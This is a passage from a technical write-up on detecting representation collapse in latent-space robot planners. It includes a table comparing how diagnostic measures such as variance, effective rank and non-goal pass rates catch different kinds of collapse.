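The test's usefulness depends on which non-goal states it includes. When the goal was to be at position 10 with the key and the key had a weight of 0.3, every wrong position failed the threshold, but position 10 without the key passed. The set should therefore include states that differ from the goal in only one important variable. For a robot, one can put the arm in its goal pose, place the cube at several wrong positions and take a picture of each. For a planner without a threshold, one can check whether any of these pictures has a smaller latent distance to the goal than a picture with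 the cube in place and the arm slightly off.

The table compares the measures, assuming that rank is computed after subtracting the mean. Complete collapse here includes embeddings that are nearly, but not exactly, identical. The last column covers the case where the embedding contains a variable, such as the cube's position, that hardly affects the distance.

| Measure | Complete collapse | Dimensional collapse | Slow-feature collapse | Goal variable with little weight |
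|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance per coordinate | Detects it: every variance is near 0 | Partly: finds constant coordinates but not copies | Misses it: episodes still differ | Misses it: other variables keep the variance high |
| Mean pairwise distance | Detects it: the distance is near 0 | Misses it: one direction can supply all the distance | Misses it unless both states come from the same episode | Misses it: the arm can supply the distance |
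| Mean cosine similarity | Partly: near 1 at a nonzero point, but unchanged by shrinking towards zero | Misses it: opposite points on a line can average about 0 | Misses it: episodes can point in different directions | Misses it: the variable barely changes the angle |
| Numerical feature rank | Detects it once the spread falls below the cut-off | Detects it if the lost directions fall below the cut-off | Misses it: backgrounds can fill every direction | Misses it: any direction above the cut-off counts fully |
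| Threshold rank | Misses shrinking: dividing by the total removes scale | Detects it: few directions reach 99% | Misses it: backgrounds can fill every direction | Misses it: the count doesn't identify variables |
| Effective rank (RankMe) | Misses shrinking: dividing by the total removes scale | Detects it: a few large shares lower the entropy | Misses it: backgrounds can fill every direction | Partly: an uneven spectrum is a hint, but an even one can hide the problem |
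| Within-episode share χ | Misses shrinking: both variances shrink together | Misses it: one direction can vary within episodes | Detects it: the share is near 0 | Misses it: the arm's movement keeps the share high |
| Rank correlation with true distance | Misses shrinking: the order stays the same | Detects it if the lost direction affects true distance | Detects it if all states come from one episode | Detects it if true distance measures only that variable |
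| Share of non-goal states that pass | Detects it at a fixed threshold: nearly all pass | Detects it if the states differ from the goal in the lost direction | Detects it if the states come from the goal's episode | Detects it if the states differ from the goal only in that variable |
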